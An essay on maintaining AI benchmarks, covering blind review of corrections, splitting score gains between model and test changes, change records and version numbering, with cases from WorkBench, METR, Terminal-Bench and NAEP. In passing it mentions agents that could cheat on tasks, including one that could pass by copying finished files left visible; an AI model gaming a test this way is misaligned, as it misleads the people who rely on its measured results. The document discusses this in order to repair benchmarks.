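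Reviewers should not know which model gave an answer, or which answer the benchmark currently counts as correct. A maintainer can first ask them to answer the question themselves, then show them the competing answers in random order. Blinding is harder for long pieces of work, because the style may reveal which model wrote them.

*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, shows how useful a blind check of both passes and failures can be. People regraded a sample of decisions by an AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, without seeing its verdicts. They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 failures. Correcting only the failures would have added 16 passes to the sample, but correcting the 12 wrong passes as well reduced the net gain to four.

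The maintainers should choose people who don't work for a company on the leaderboard to make the final decision. These reviewers can settle cases by a majority rule fixed in advance, as the lexicographers did, and list the cases they can't resolve. Three reviewers who consult the same AI model before answering are not independent. Adding a specialist who solves the problem unaided guards against shared errors better than adding another company's model.

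An accepted correction should then apply to every model. *The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, began by checking only a few systems' wrong answers for valid alternatives. Its creators realised that this was unfair but could not check all 18,866 distinct wrong answers, so they reviewed every remaining answer that occurred at least six times and rescored all the systems with the longer key. This is much fairer, although a model that gives an unusual but valid answer may still lose the point.

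Outside review takes a lot of work, since having five engineers check each of 286 tasks requires 1,430 individual reviews. Maintainers can avoid much of that work by reserving panels for disputes that need judgment. When a short program can show that a puzzle has no solution, an outsider only has to check the program and run it.

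## How can scores be compared across versions of a test?

Once maintainers accept a correction, scores from before and after it no longer come from the same test. To compare an old model's score on the old version with a new model's score on the corrected one, an evaluator needs a third score, the old model's on the corrected version. The apparent gain then splits into two parts:

apparent gain = (new model on new test − old model on new test) + (old model on new test − old model on old test)

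The first bracket is the difference in score between two models on the same test, and the second is the difference between two versions of the test for the same model.

Styles and Miller re-ran GPT-4 on both versions of WorkBench. It scored 49% on the old tasks and 57% on the corrected ones, where Claude Fable 5 scored 97.7%. Their abstract compares Claude Fable 5 with the 43% that GPT-4 scored in 2024, a rise of 54.7 points. Of that rise, 6 points separate GPT-4's 2024 score from its re-run on the old tasks, 8 separate its re-run scores on the old and corrected tasks, and 40.7 separate the two models on the corrected tasks.

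| Step | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run GPT-4 on the old tasks | 43% → 49% | 6.0 |
| Move GPT-4 to the corrected tasks | 49% → 57% | 8.0 |
| Replace GPT-4 with Claude Fable 5 | 57% → 97.7% | 40.7 |

About a quarter of the rise therefore did not come from a better model. Styles and Miller also write that completion on the corrected benchmark has roughly doubled since 2024, but this is true only if the starting point is the 43% from the uncorrected benchmark. Claude Fable 5 completes 1.7 times as many of the corrected tasks as GPT-4.

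They don't explain the first six points. The most likely cause is a change in the harness. In 2024 GPT-4 had to write its tool calls as ordinary text in a set format, whereas the 2026 harness uses the structured tool-calling interface that model providers now offer. Styles and Miller report that this change removed the formatting failures that had dominated the 2024 results, but they don't say whether GPT-4's re-run used the new harness. This explanation fits a result from 2024, when letting GPT-4 retry after a formatting failure raised its score from 43% to 49%. Chance may also have contributed, since the difference between two runs of 690 tasks can have a standard error of up to about 2.7 points.

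GPT-4's eight-point gain from the corrections is large for the number of tasks involved. Styles and Miller count 56 tasks with a changed answer key or wording, and 90 to 95 (about 14%) if they include changes to the data and the grading. Eight points is about 55 tasks, so GPT-4 would have had to newly pass more than half of even the larger group. Some of its gain may have come from the new tool descriptions, which an agent reads on every task. The higher search limit applies only to the project board, so it can have helped on only a few tasks. It was a correction, because the old limit of five results had made some counting tasks impossible. Calendar searches still stop at five results, and cancelling all of Sam's meetings takes as many searches as it did in 2024.

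Even the last 40.7 points may not all reflect greater ability. WorkBench has been public since 2024 and has no private tasks, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. For this reason, Styles and Miller call their results over time an upper bound on real progress.

### Why the split depends on the model

The formula measures the correction on the old model. An evaluator could measure it on the new model instead:

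apparent gain = (new model on new test − new model on old test) + (new model on old test − old model on old test)

This needs Claude Fable 5's score on the old tasks, which Styles and Miller don't report. We can estimate it by assuming that 14% of the old tasks rejected every answer and the rest were sound. Any model's old score would then be 86% of its new one. That gives 49% for GPT-4, which matches the re-run, and 84% for Claude Fable 5.

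| | Old tasks | Corrected tasks | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 57% | 8.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84% (estimate) | 97.7% | 13.7 points |
| Gap between the models | 35.0 points | 40.7 points | |

The 48.7-point rise can be split into 40.7 points from the models and 8.0 from the test, or 35.0 and 13.7, depending on which model is used to measure the effect of the correction. The correction raises Claude Fable 5's score more because it would have answered more of the faulty tasks correctly. In general, if every answer is marked wrong on a share f of the tasks, the two estimates of the correction differ by f times the gap between the models on the corrected test. Here the difference is 0.14 × 40.7 = 5.7 points.

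Both splits are valid, but they measure different things. The gap on the corrected tasks is the better measure of how much stronger Claude Fable 5 is, because fewer faults distort it. The 13.7 points are the better estimate of how much lower Claude Fable 5's score would have been without the repairs. The new harness could have the opposite pattern, helping GPT-4 a lot but doing little for a model that rarely makes formatting mistakes. A claim that a change "was worth eight points" therefore means little unless we know which model it refers to.

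Finding the missing score would have cost little. Styles and Miller estimate that running Claude Fable 5 costs at most $0.355 per task, or $245 for all 690 tasks.

### Re-running every model

The most reliable way to compare models after a test is corrected is to run them all on the new version with the same harness and stop using the old scores. Styles and Miller did this for 24 models, from GPT-3.5-turbo at 31.3% to Claude Fable 5. Readers can compare any two of those scores without having to work out how much of the difference came from changes to the test.

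Comparing versions of a test is often difficult because old models are hard to rerun. When METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, changed its test suite in January 2026, it re-estimated scores for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, some needed large changes to the software that connects a model to its tools, and some had been too weak to affect the trend. METR had run two models on the new tasks shortly before the developer withdrew those models.

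A model can also change while keeping its name. Given all the tools, GPT-3.5 scored 0% on WorkBench in 2024, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 31.3% in 2026. The corrections to the test are unlikely to explain such a large rise, which probably comes from the new harness or a later version of the model.

### Regrading stored answers

If a correction changes only the answer key or the grader, the maintainers can regrade the models' old replies, as Xiao and Cai did with the LegalBench tax questions. This works even for models that no longer exist, but the prompts must stay the same and, for agents, the tools must behave as before. Maintainers could regrade old WorkBench runs after correcting a date in the key, but not after rewriting the tool descriptions.

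Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a change of grader for the 1,324 hard school and university mathematics problems on a public leaderboard. The change applied to all 3,751 models ever submitted. The old grader required each reply to end with a fixed sentence containing the answer, so it missed answers that a model had introduced in other words or put in a box, as mathematicians often do. It also failed to read many sets, intervals, matrices and percentages.

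Hugging Face replaced the grader by changing three lines of code. It says it re-evaluated the models but doesn't say whether it reused their stored replies, which a change of grader alone would have allowed. On average, a model was credited with solving 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box, almost tripled. In extreme cases, a model gained nearly 90 points on one of the two algebra sections. The top four places on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, but some models climbed 200 places or more.

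Because the effect varied so much, Hugging Face could not have corrected the scores by testing a few models and adding 4.66 points to the rest. That would have left DeepSeek's scores far too low and given extra points to models that had always used the expected format.

The new grader is also more lenient in some ways, such as accepting 0.333333 for 1/3, and Hugging Face doesn't report checking whether wrong answers now pass. One of its examples shows the new grader extracting 4 from a boxed 41, which is either a misprint or a remaining fault. Even so, Hugging Face applied the same new rule to every answer from every model, which is fairer than regrading only the models whose developers had complained.

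### Running a few models on both versions

When re-running or regrading everything is impractical, evaluators can run a few models on both versions, which is called a bridge study. METR in effect did this when it re-estimated models' 50% time horizons on a new version of its test. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their grading was faulty or an agent could easily cheat on them. Some of these revisions changed only METR's estimate of how long the task takes a person.

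| Model | Horizon on old suite (minutes) | Horizon on new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single factor would convert old scores to new ones, because the horizons of weak models fell and those of strong models rose. Mixing versions can also exaggerate the gap between models. Opus 4.5's horizon on the new suite is 2.3 times GPT-5's on the old suite, but the ratio is 2.1 when both are measured on the old suite and 1.5 when both are measured on the new one.

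The revision also changed METR's estimate of the speed of progress. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two trends don't cover exactly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers the better suite worth the change. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is weak evidence that the revision made no difference. Those intervals are very wide, and they show how much a horizon might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas these two suites share most of their tasks.

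METR had changed its harness at the same time, and it measured the harness's effect separately by running five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old one. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same horizons with either harness. METR concluded that the harness explained only a small part of the changes. Styles and Miller could have explained WorkBench's first six points with a similar test on GPT-4.

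The large percentage falls for GPT-4 may reflect small changes in performance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take two to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Within that range, a slightly lower success rate can shorten a horizon by several minutes. Fithian also found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

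METR didn't re-run the three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. To estimate the trend since 2019, it combined their old horizons with the new horizons of later models and got a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. This is weaker evidence of a stable trend than it seems, because it depends on the assumption that the oldest models' horizons would not have changed. The horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell. If the three older models' horizons had fallen by a similar proportion, the long-run trend would be steeper.

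### A correction that lowered METR's own figures

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, without changing any task or running any model again. It predicts a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The software chose the values that best fitted the results after subtracting a penalty that grew with β². METR (2026) explains that this made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the suite, so few tasks show where its success rate drops to half, and a flatter curve puts that point at a longer task length. For the weakest models, the penalty tended to shorten the horizon.

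Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours, the figure given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, to just under 12. The mistake had inflated the figures that attract the most attention, and METR corrected them for every model. This is better evidence of impartiality than another upward correction would have been. METR then tested other reasonable ways of fitting the curve and reported that most would lower recent 50% horizons further.

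Higher scores can produce a lower horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve could drop more steeply without the failures on short tasks. Repairing a faulty short task could therefore shorten the reported horizon of a model that then passes it.

The choice of tasks matters more than the March mistake did. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. METR traced the drop almost entirely to a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well.

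### Linking versions through unchanged items

If nobody can run the old models again, an evaluator may still have their results on items that both versions share. Educational testers use such items to put scores from different test forms on one scale, a method called common-item equating.

Suppose an old model scored 50% on the old version of a test and 60% on the items shared by both versions. A new model scores 85% on the new version and 80% on the shared items. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the models score 0.41 and 1.39 on the shared items, a difference of 0.98. The old model's 50% on the old version is 0 on this scale, so the new model should score 0.98 on the old version, which is 73%. Of the 35-point gain from 50% to 85%, about 23 points come from the model and 12 from the change in the test.

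The calculation assumes that the models differ by the same amount on the shared items as on the rest of the old test, and that the shared items are equally hard in both versions. NAEP's *Context Effects*, technical documentation for a US school survey, explains what the second assumption requires. The chance of a correct answer must depend only on the test-taker's ability and the item's properties, not on the item's position, the items around it or the time available. *Context Effects* acknowledges that real tests always violate this requirement to some extent, so the question is whether the conclusions still hold.

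An AI model usually gets each item separately, so neighbouring items matter less than they do for a pupil working through a booklet. But the harness, time limit and tool descriptions are also part of an item's context. Most WorkBench tasks kept their wording and answer key in 2026, but agents now get clearer tool descriptions. In METR's suite, 102 of the 228 tasks were unchanged, and for another 13, only the estimate of how long they take a person changed.

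The items shared between versions are the ones that have been public longest. If the new model memorised some of them, linking scores through them will overestimate its ability. If both models pass nearly all of them, they provide little information for linking the scores.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track what they know over time. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that reading scores fell substantially between 1984 and 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. This was apparently the first such abnormal result in the survey's 18 years, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988). The testing company delayed publication by more than five months while it looked for an explanation.

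The US Education Department appointed a panel of 15 experts, most of whom blamed changes in the test and how it was given (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). The 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the school year than the 1984 one, and pupils had to answer more questions about their background. The panel suggested that these changes had hurt weaker pupils most, since the gap between high and low scores had widened. It also thought the 1984 results might have been unusually high, because a temporary rise in the number of weaker students leaving school would have raised the average for 17-year-olds.

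One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She argued that the fall was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a large fall in two years.

Reanalysing the 1986 answers could not show whether the fall in scores was genuine, because the test had changed at the same time as any change in the pupils. NAEP therefore tested pupils again in 1988 to find out. In a bridge study in education, comparable groups of pupils take the old and new forms of a test in the same year, so a difference between the groups' scores is probably due to the forms.

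The follow-up attributed most of the apparent drop to changes in the test. Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that average reading proficiency fell only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and was back at its 1984 level in 1988. The larger apparent fall probably arose because the 1986 test put questions from 1984 in a different context. But the analysts said they did not fully understand the results, and NAEP again left 1986 out of its trend. Zwick (1992) attributes the apparent drop only "in part" to changes in the order and context of the questions, so the evidence doesn't rule out some real decline.

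In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) drew a maxim from the episode: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after those questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

### Freezing a flawed test or repairing it

Taken literally, the maxim means maintainers should leave a faulty benchmark alone. NAEP followed it by keeping two tests. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, the long-term series allowed direct comparisons of reading scores from 1970–71 to 2012. The main assessment can follow changes in teaching, but its trends begin only in 1990 for mathematics and 1992 for reading, and they don't quite match the long-term trends where the two overlap.

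Freezing the test suits a school survey better than an AI benchmark. The average ability of a country's pupils changes little in two years, so even a small change in the test can hide a real change or look like one. If the pupils' ability stays about the same, a faulty question also lowers their score by about the same amount each time, and the error largely cancels out of the trend. With AI models, the error grows because the models improve so quickly. In the WorkBench estimate, the same faulty tasks lowered GPT-4's score by eight points and Claude Fable 5's by nearly 14. A frozen WorkBench would therefore have understated the gap between the two models. Its scores could not have risen above about 86%, so they would later have levelled off as if progress had stopped.

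Repairing the test also creates a problem, because old scores can no longer be compared directly with new ones. For most AI benchmarks I think this is the smaller problem, provided the maintainers run several models on both versions before they retire the old one. These should include weak and strong models, because the same correction can affect them differently, and models from several developers, because formatting habits differ. The maintainers should do this while the old models are still available. They should also keep the old version, as METR does in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which offers both sets of estimates.

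Temporarily freezing a test makes sense when someone is partway through an experiment or has tied a decision to a score on the old version. They can finish on that version and report the score from the corrected version beside the old score. Otherwise they might pass or fail a system only because the test changed.

A bridge study can't help much when the new version measures something different. METR updated its evaluations again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Running an old model on such tasks would show how it performs on them, but its earlier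 coding results still wouldn't measure judgment. After that kind of change, the maintainers should start a new series of scores.

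## What should be recorded when a test changes?

Whether maintainers repair a test or start a new series of scores, readers need to know which version a score comes from and how that version differs from the last one. Maintainers can tell them in a change record, a dated entry that they publish with the test. The cases so far suggest seven fields:

1. The version number and date, so that anyone who quotes a score can quote the version with it.
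2. Which items changed, what was wrong with each, and whether the sound items are still as hard as before. Changes to the grader, tools and time limits belong here too.
3. Who proposed each change and who approved it, including any ties to a company whose models take the test.
4. Which answers the reviewers read, with the share of passes as well as the share of failures.
5. The scores of the same models before and after, with the number of items each model gained and lost.
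6. Where readers can find the old version.
7. Which published figures no longer compare with the new ones.

Changes to time limits should be recorded, though they are easy to leave out because they look like a technical detail. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with two harnesses. It scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus-2. When they extended the time limits 32-fold, most of the gap disappeared, so the score with Terminus-2 had been lower mainly because that harness was slower. Lengthening a time limit can therefore change some scores as much as correcting dozens of answer keys.

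The scores from before and after the change should come from the same harness and the same provider (the company whose servers run the model). The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI ran one open model, GLM-4.6, through 15 providers. The model scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some and below 40% with others. If maintainers switched providers between the two runs, readers could mistake the provider's effect for the effect of the repair.

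### An invented entry

Suppose the mailbox benchmark has 1,000 items, and 84 of them come from the faulty template about emails in the last N days. Once the maintainers have fixed it, a complete record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | 1.1.0, 9 November 2026. Replaces 1.0.0. |
| Changes and reasons | We corrected 80 answer keys. The generator subtracted N from today's date instead of N − 1. The template's other four keys were already right, because no mail arrived on the extra day. The prompts, emails, tools and limits are the same as before, so the items are as hard as they were. |
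| Proposed by | An engineer at the company that makes Model C, who sent us a hand count for one item. |
| Approved by | Two maintainers who work for none of the companies on the leaderboard. They counted the emails for 20 items by hand without seeing any model's answers. A separate program that reads the printed prompts then recomputed all 84 keys. |
| Answers reviewed | All stored replies to the 84 items, passes and failures alike. Nobody reviewed the other 916 items. |
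| Scores | We regraded the stored replies of all three models on the leaderboard (table below). |
| Old version | 1.0.0 remains on the download page, with its original scores. |
| Figures that no longer compare | Every score from before 9 November, including those in our paper and in the launch post for Model C. |

| Model | Score on 1.0.0 | Items gained | Items lost | Score on 1.1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
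| A | 41.2% | 30 | 12 | 43.0% |
| B | 70.6% | 60 | 6 | 76.0% |
| C | 83.0% | 74 | 2 | 90.2% |

The lost items are those on which a model had made the same counting mistake as the generator.

Suppose the maintainers had replaced the keys without recording the change. A month later, another company announces that Model D scores 94.0% on the mailbox benchmark, up from 83.0% for Model C. Both scores are accurate, but they come from different versions of the benchmark. Of the 11.0-point rise, 7.2 points come from the corrected keys and 3.8 from the better model. Readers of the announcement have no way to know this.

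The reader would also misjudge models that haven't changed. Someone who compares Model C's new score with an old score for Model B sees a gap of 19.6 points, but the gap on the corrected test is 14.2. A footnote such as "scores use an updated benchmark" wouldn't fix this, because the correction raised one model's score by 1.8 points and another's by 7.2. The reader also wouldn't know that the proposal came from the company that gained most, or that nobody had checked 916 of the items.

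### What a version number can and can't tell the reader

Several software libraries for running benchmarks attach a version number to each test. One of the most widely used is lm-evaluation-harness, maintained by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Its guide *Your First Task* tells task authors to put a version field in each task's settings, raise the number after any "breaking change" and add a line to a changelog. The guide doesn't define a breaking change, so two authors could treat the same repair differently.

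Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests hosted by the UK government, has a stricter rule. Its *Task Versioning* gives each test a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number rises whenever a change, such as a new prompt, a scoring fix or a dataset edit, could make one model's results differ between versions. The letter changes when users have to alter the commands that run the test, for example because the author renamed a setting. The software stores the number in each run's log, and users can install an older release to run an older version.

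According to Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, results are comparable when two logs have the same version number. A matching number means that the tests are comparable, but the logs can still come from different providers.

The command-line benchmark now uses three numbers, x.y.z, which indicate what a change means for old results. In its announcement of version 4.0, Terminal-Bench explains them as follows:

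- A rise in x means rerun. The agent's prompt, tools, limits or set of tasks has changed, so old attempts no longer count.
- A rise in y means regrade. Only the grading has changed, so the maintainers can apply the new grader to stored work.
- A rise in z means reuse. The change affects documentation or something similar, and old scores stand.

Under this scheme, the invented mailbox entry goes from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 because the prompts stayed the same and the maintainers only had to regrade old replies.

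Terminal-Bench counts pinning a dependency, which means fixing the exact version of outside software that a task relies on, as a "reuse" change. That is right if the task still works. But Buchanan and colleagues found that outside changes had affected 12 tasks in version 2.0 after its release. If pinning makes a broken task solvable again, scores from the broken period can't be compared with later ones.

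A version number doesn't show how much scores moved. It would rise by one both for a repair that changed scores by a tenth of a point and for LegalBench's decimal-point fix, which changed them by about 80 points.

### FrontierMath's three-sentence changelog

The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page has one entry, dated 12 June 2026. It lists the new version number and how many problems Epoch AI corrected and removed in each tier, and it links to version 1. A reader who finds an old score can therefore check which page describes the problems and rules behind it. Many benchmarks don't make this possible.

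Epoch AI removed five of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (1.7%) but seven of the 50 in Tier 4 (14%), the hardest tier, a difference that the overall figure of 42% doesn't show. The entry gives no reason for any of the removals. Reasons matter most in Tier 4, because some of the problems removed there may have been hard rather than impossible. Although the revision raised scores substantially, the entry doesn't include scores for the same models on both versions. It also omits who approved the changes and what share of passing answers they read.

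### Gabor's proposal and Terminal-Bench's answer

In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor argues that maintainers should treat benchmarks like open-source software, letting anyone report bugs and often releasing small, numbered fixes. He disclosed that he was a research fellow at Fulcrum, a company with a tool for auditing benchmarks.

Gabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how thoroughly the tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0 check each task, and it gave 15 tasks a low rating. When he reviewed those tasks, he found that two were sound and that he lacked the expertise to judge three others. In one faulty task, the agent has to recover lost changes from a project's history, but the finished files are in a folder it can see, so it could pass by copying them.

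He wanted a version 2.1 within days that fixed only these faults. Evaluators would then rerun models on only the changed tasks and keep their other results.

Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 on 6 May. It has the same 89 tasks, 28 of them repaired. The release post sorts the faults into three types and links to a public discussion of each task. It credits the people who reported problems, especially the Chinese developer Z.AI, whose work contributed to 11 of the repairs. Terminal-Bench's *Benchmarks* page lists 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 as active, so the old version is still available.

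The release also includes the before-and-after scores that most records lack. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Their ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.96), though some agents moved by up to three places. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, but the two weakest agents lost accuracy. On the best-fit line for all 19, an agent that scored 60% on the old version would score about 64.5% on the new one. The rise of "over 10 percentage points" in the paper's abstract describes the largest gains rather than a typical one.

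The AI reviewers checked all 89 tasks for tests that accept wrong work as well as tests that reject correct work, and some of the 28 repairs made tasks stricter. This makes the release better evidence than one whose review started only from failures.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the kind of release Gabor asked for, although 28 repairs at once is more than a small fix. Its records are also inconsistent. The number of modified tasks is 28 in the release post but 26 on Harbor, the platform that distributes the dataset. The number of faults attributed to changes in outside software or websites is nine in the post but 12 in the paper.

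The post says that the tests for query-optimize, a database task, expected one dialect of SQL while the instructions asked for another. The paper says instead that the tests required an unaltered database file and the instructions didn't mention this. Both may be true, but a reader who wants to know why the task changed has to consult several documents. A single list with one line per task would avoid this.

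Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench is closer to routine maintenance. It fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, with reasons given for the removals: two tasks were saturated, models refused two, solutions to two had become public, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Each task has its own changelog, and anyone can follow the fixes planned for the next releases.

Terminal-Bench acknowledges that the version number is likely to mislead readers at first, because they expect "4.0" to be a new benchmark. Under the older convention it would have been 3.1. In 4.0, removing tasks that every leading model passes lowers scores, while the new eight-hour limit per task can raise them. The announcement reports fewer timeouts and errors than in 3.0, but it doesn't list the same models' scores on both versions, so readers can't tell which effect is larger.

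### When the name stays and the test underneath changes

The analytics firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one number, its Intelligence Index, and often changes the components. In version 4.1, on 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights. In version 4.2, on 4 September, it dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and added harder tests. In version 4.3, it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and also replaced one other component.

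GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 53 on version 4.3, level with Claude Fable 5.1 at the top. Part of the difference from any earlier score comes from the new components. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Astra has 87.4%. On version 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 59.1%. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the index, so this replacement alone would lower Astra's index by about 2.8 points:

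0.10 × (87.4 − 59.1) = 2.8

This is only an estimate, because the two Terminal-Bench scores may come from different harnesses. But a reader who saw the index fall by that much between versions might conclude that Astra had become worse, even though the drop came only from a harder test.

Artificial Analysis deserves credit for numbering each version of its index and publishing the replaced tests, the weights and the reasons. But its announcement of version 4.3 doesn't list the models' 4.2 scores beside the new ones, so readers can't tell from it how much the scores shifted. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology page, the index is now at version 5.0.1 and gives its four categories equal weights, so scores from September aren't comparable with current ones either.

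The ARC Prize foundation faced a similar problem with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts models into unfamiliar games whose rules they have to discover. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models.

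Both results are legitimate, and a customer whose software preserves reasoning in the same way may care more about the second. But the opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% without naming a harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, reports that many outlets then compared this figure with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

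| Comparison | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Astra with the Provider Adapter, Sol with the Standard harness | 92.1 |
| Both with the Standard harness | 54.9 |

The harness therefore accounts for 37.2 points of the gap that most people saw. OpenAI had reason to know how much these settings matter, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations.

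Smaller omissions are even easier to overlook. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and disclosed this. Suppose a model passes 334 of those 477, or 70.0%. Its score on the full benchmark would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4% if it passed them all. That 4.6-point range is wider than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

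The disclosure gets lost because people copy the number without the note. A chart has room for "70%" and the benchmark's name, someone copies those to a leaderboard, and a journalist copies them from there. Readers can't tell from "70%" that 23 problems are missing. People are more likely to keep the qualification if it is part of the number or the name, as in "334 of 477" or "ARC-AGI-3 Standard".

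### What NIST's draft guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

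NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and international guidance that NAAIMES published in July still links to the draft. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes that the NIST centre responsible for the draft has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The draft asks evaluators to define clear objectives and then choose benchmarks that meet them, according to a comment from Princeton researchers. The trade publication ExecutiveGov adds that evaluators should document what each benchmark measures, which protocol they used and how comparable the results are with others. The draft's "Report Qualified Claims" practice would make it hard to quote Astra's 99.9% without naming the harness, or to present a score on 477 problems as a score on 500.

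However, the draft is mainly for people who run evaluations, while a change record has to come from the people who maintain the test. An evaluator can't report the effect of a repair that the maintainers never measured. The Box Commons, a small organisation, also objects in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft doesn't specify which events should lead to a new evaluation. A new version of the benchmark would be an obvious one. The NAAIMES guidance doesn't fill this gap, since it excludes how to build evaluations and how to interpret their results.

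### Objections to detailed records

If a public record gives the corrected answer to a question from a private test, developers can train on it, even by accident. Maintainers can instead publish the number of items with each type of defect, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions and lax graders. These counts help readers predict whether scores should rise or fall without revealing anything about individual questions.

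Maintainers can also publish a hash of each item, a short string that a standard program computes from the text. Changing one character changes the string, so readers can count the items that changed between versions. An outside auditor who later sees the private items can use the hashes to confirm that they are the ones the maintainers used. Buchanan and colleagues recommend this for public tests as well, with each numbered release tied to a hash of every task.

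A simple hash doesn't keep a short answer secret. If the key to a mailbox question is a number between 0 and 500, anyone can hash all 501 possibilities and find the match. Maintainers can prevent this by adding a long random string to each item before hashing it and showing that string only to the auditor. A hash proves only that an item changed, so the auditor still has to judge whether the change was right.

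The second objection is that frequent new versions confuse readers and defeat the purpose of a benchmark. In a reply to Gabor's post, a professional benchmark maintainer argues that this purpose is to give people a fixed set of tasks on which to compare results over time.

Scheduled releases are a reasonable compromise. Maintainers could collect repairs and publish them together, perhaps twice a year, so that everyone uses the same version between releases. Known faults would stay in the test for months, but a public list of them reduces the harm. Epoch AI, for example, posted a notice about FrontierMath's errors a month before it released version 2.

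The same maintainer points out that keeping records takes work. Complex agent tests are slow to run, and developers often withdraw old models. Gabor's suggestion of rerunning only the changed tasks helps with the first problem. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, it would mean running 28 tasks instead of 89, which would save about two-thirds of the time if the tasks take roughly equally long. This works only if the harness and limits haven't changed.

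Software can write part of the record too. In the process that Buchanan and colleagues built for Terminal-Bench, an AI agent examines a task and drafts a repair, another check runs the reference solution, and a maintainer decides whether to accept the repair. The agents can't change the benchmark themselves. Each proposal shows which lines would change, so the process records proposals and approvals without extra work.

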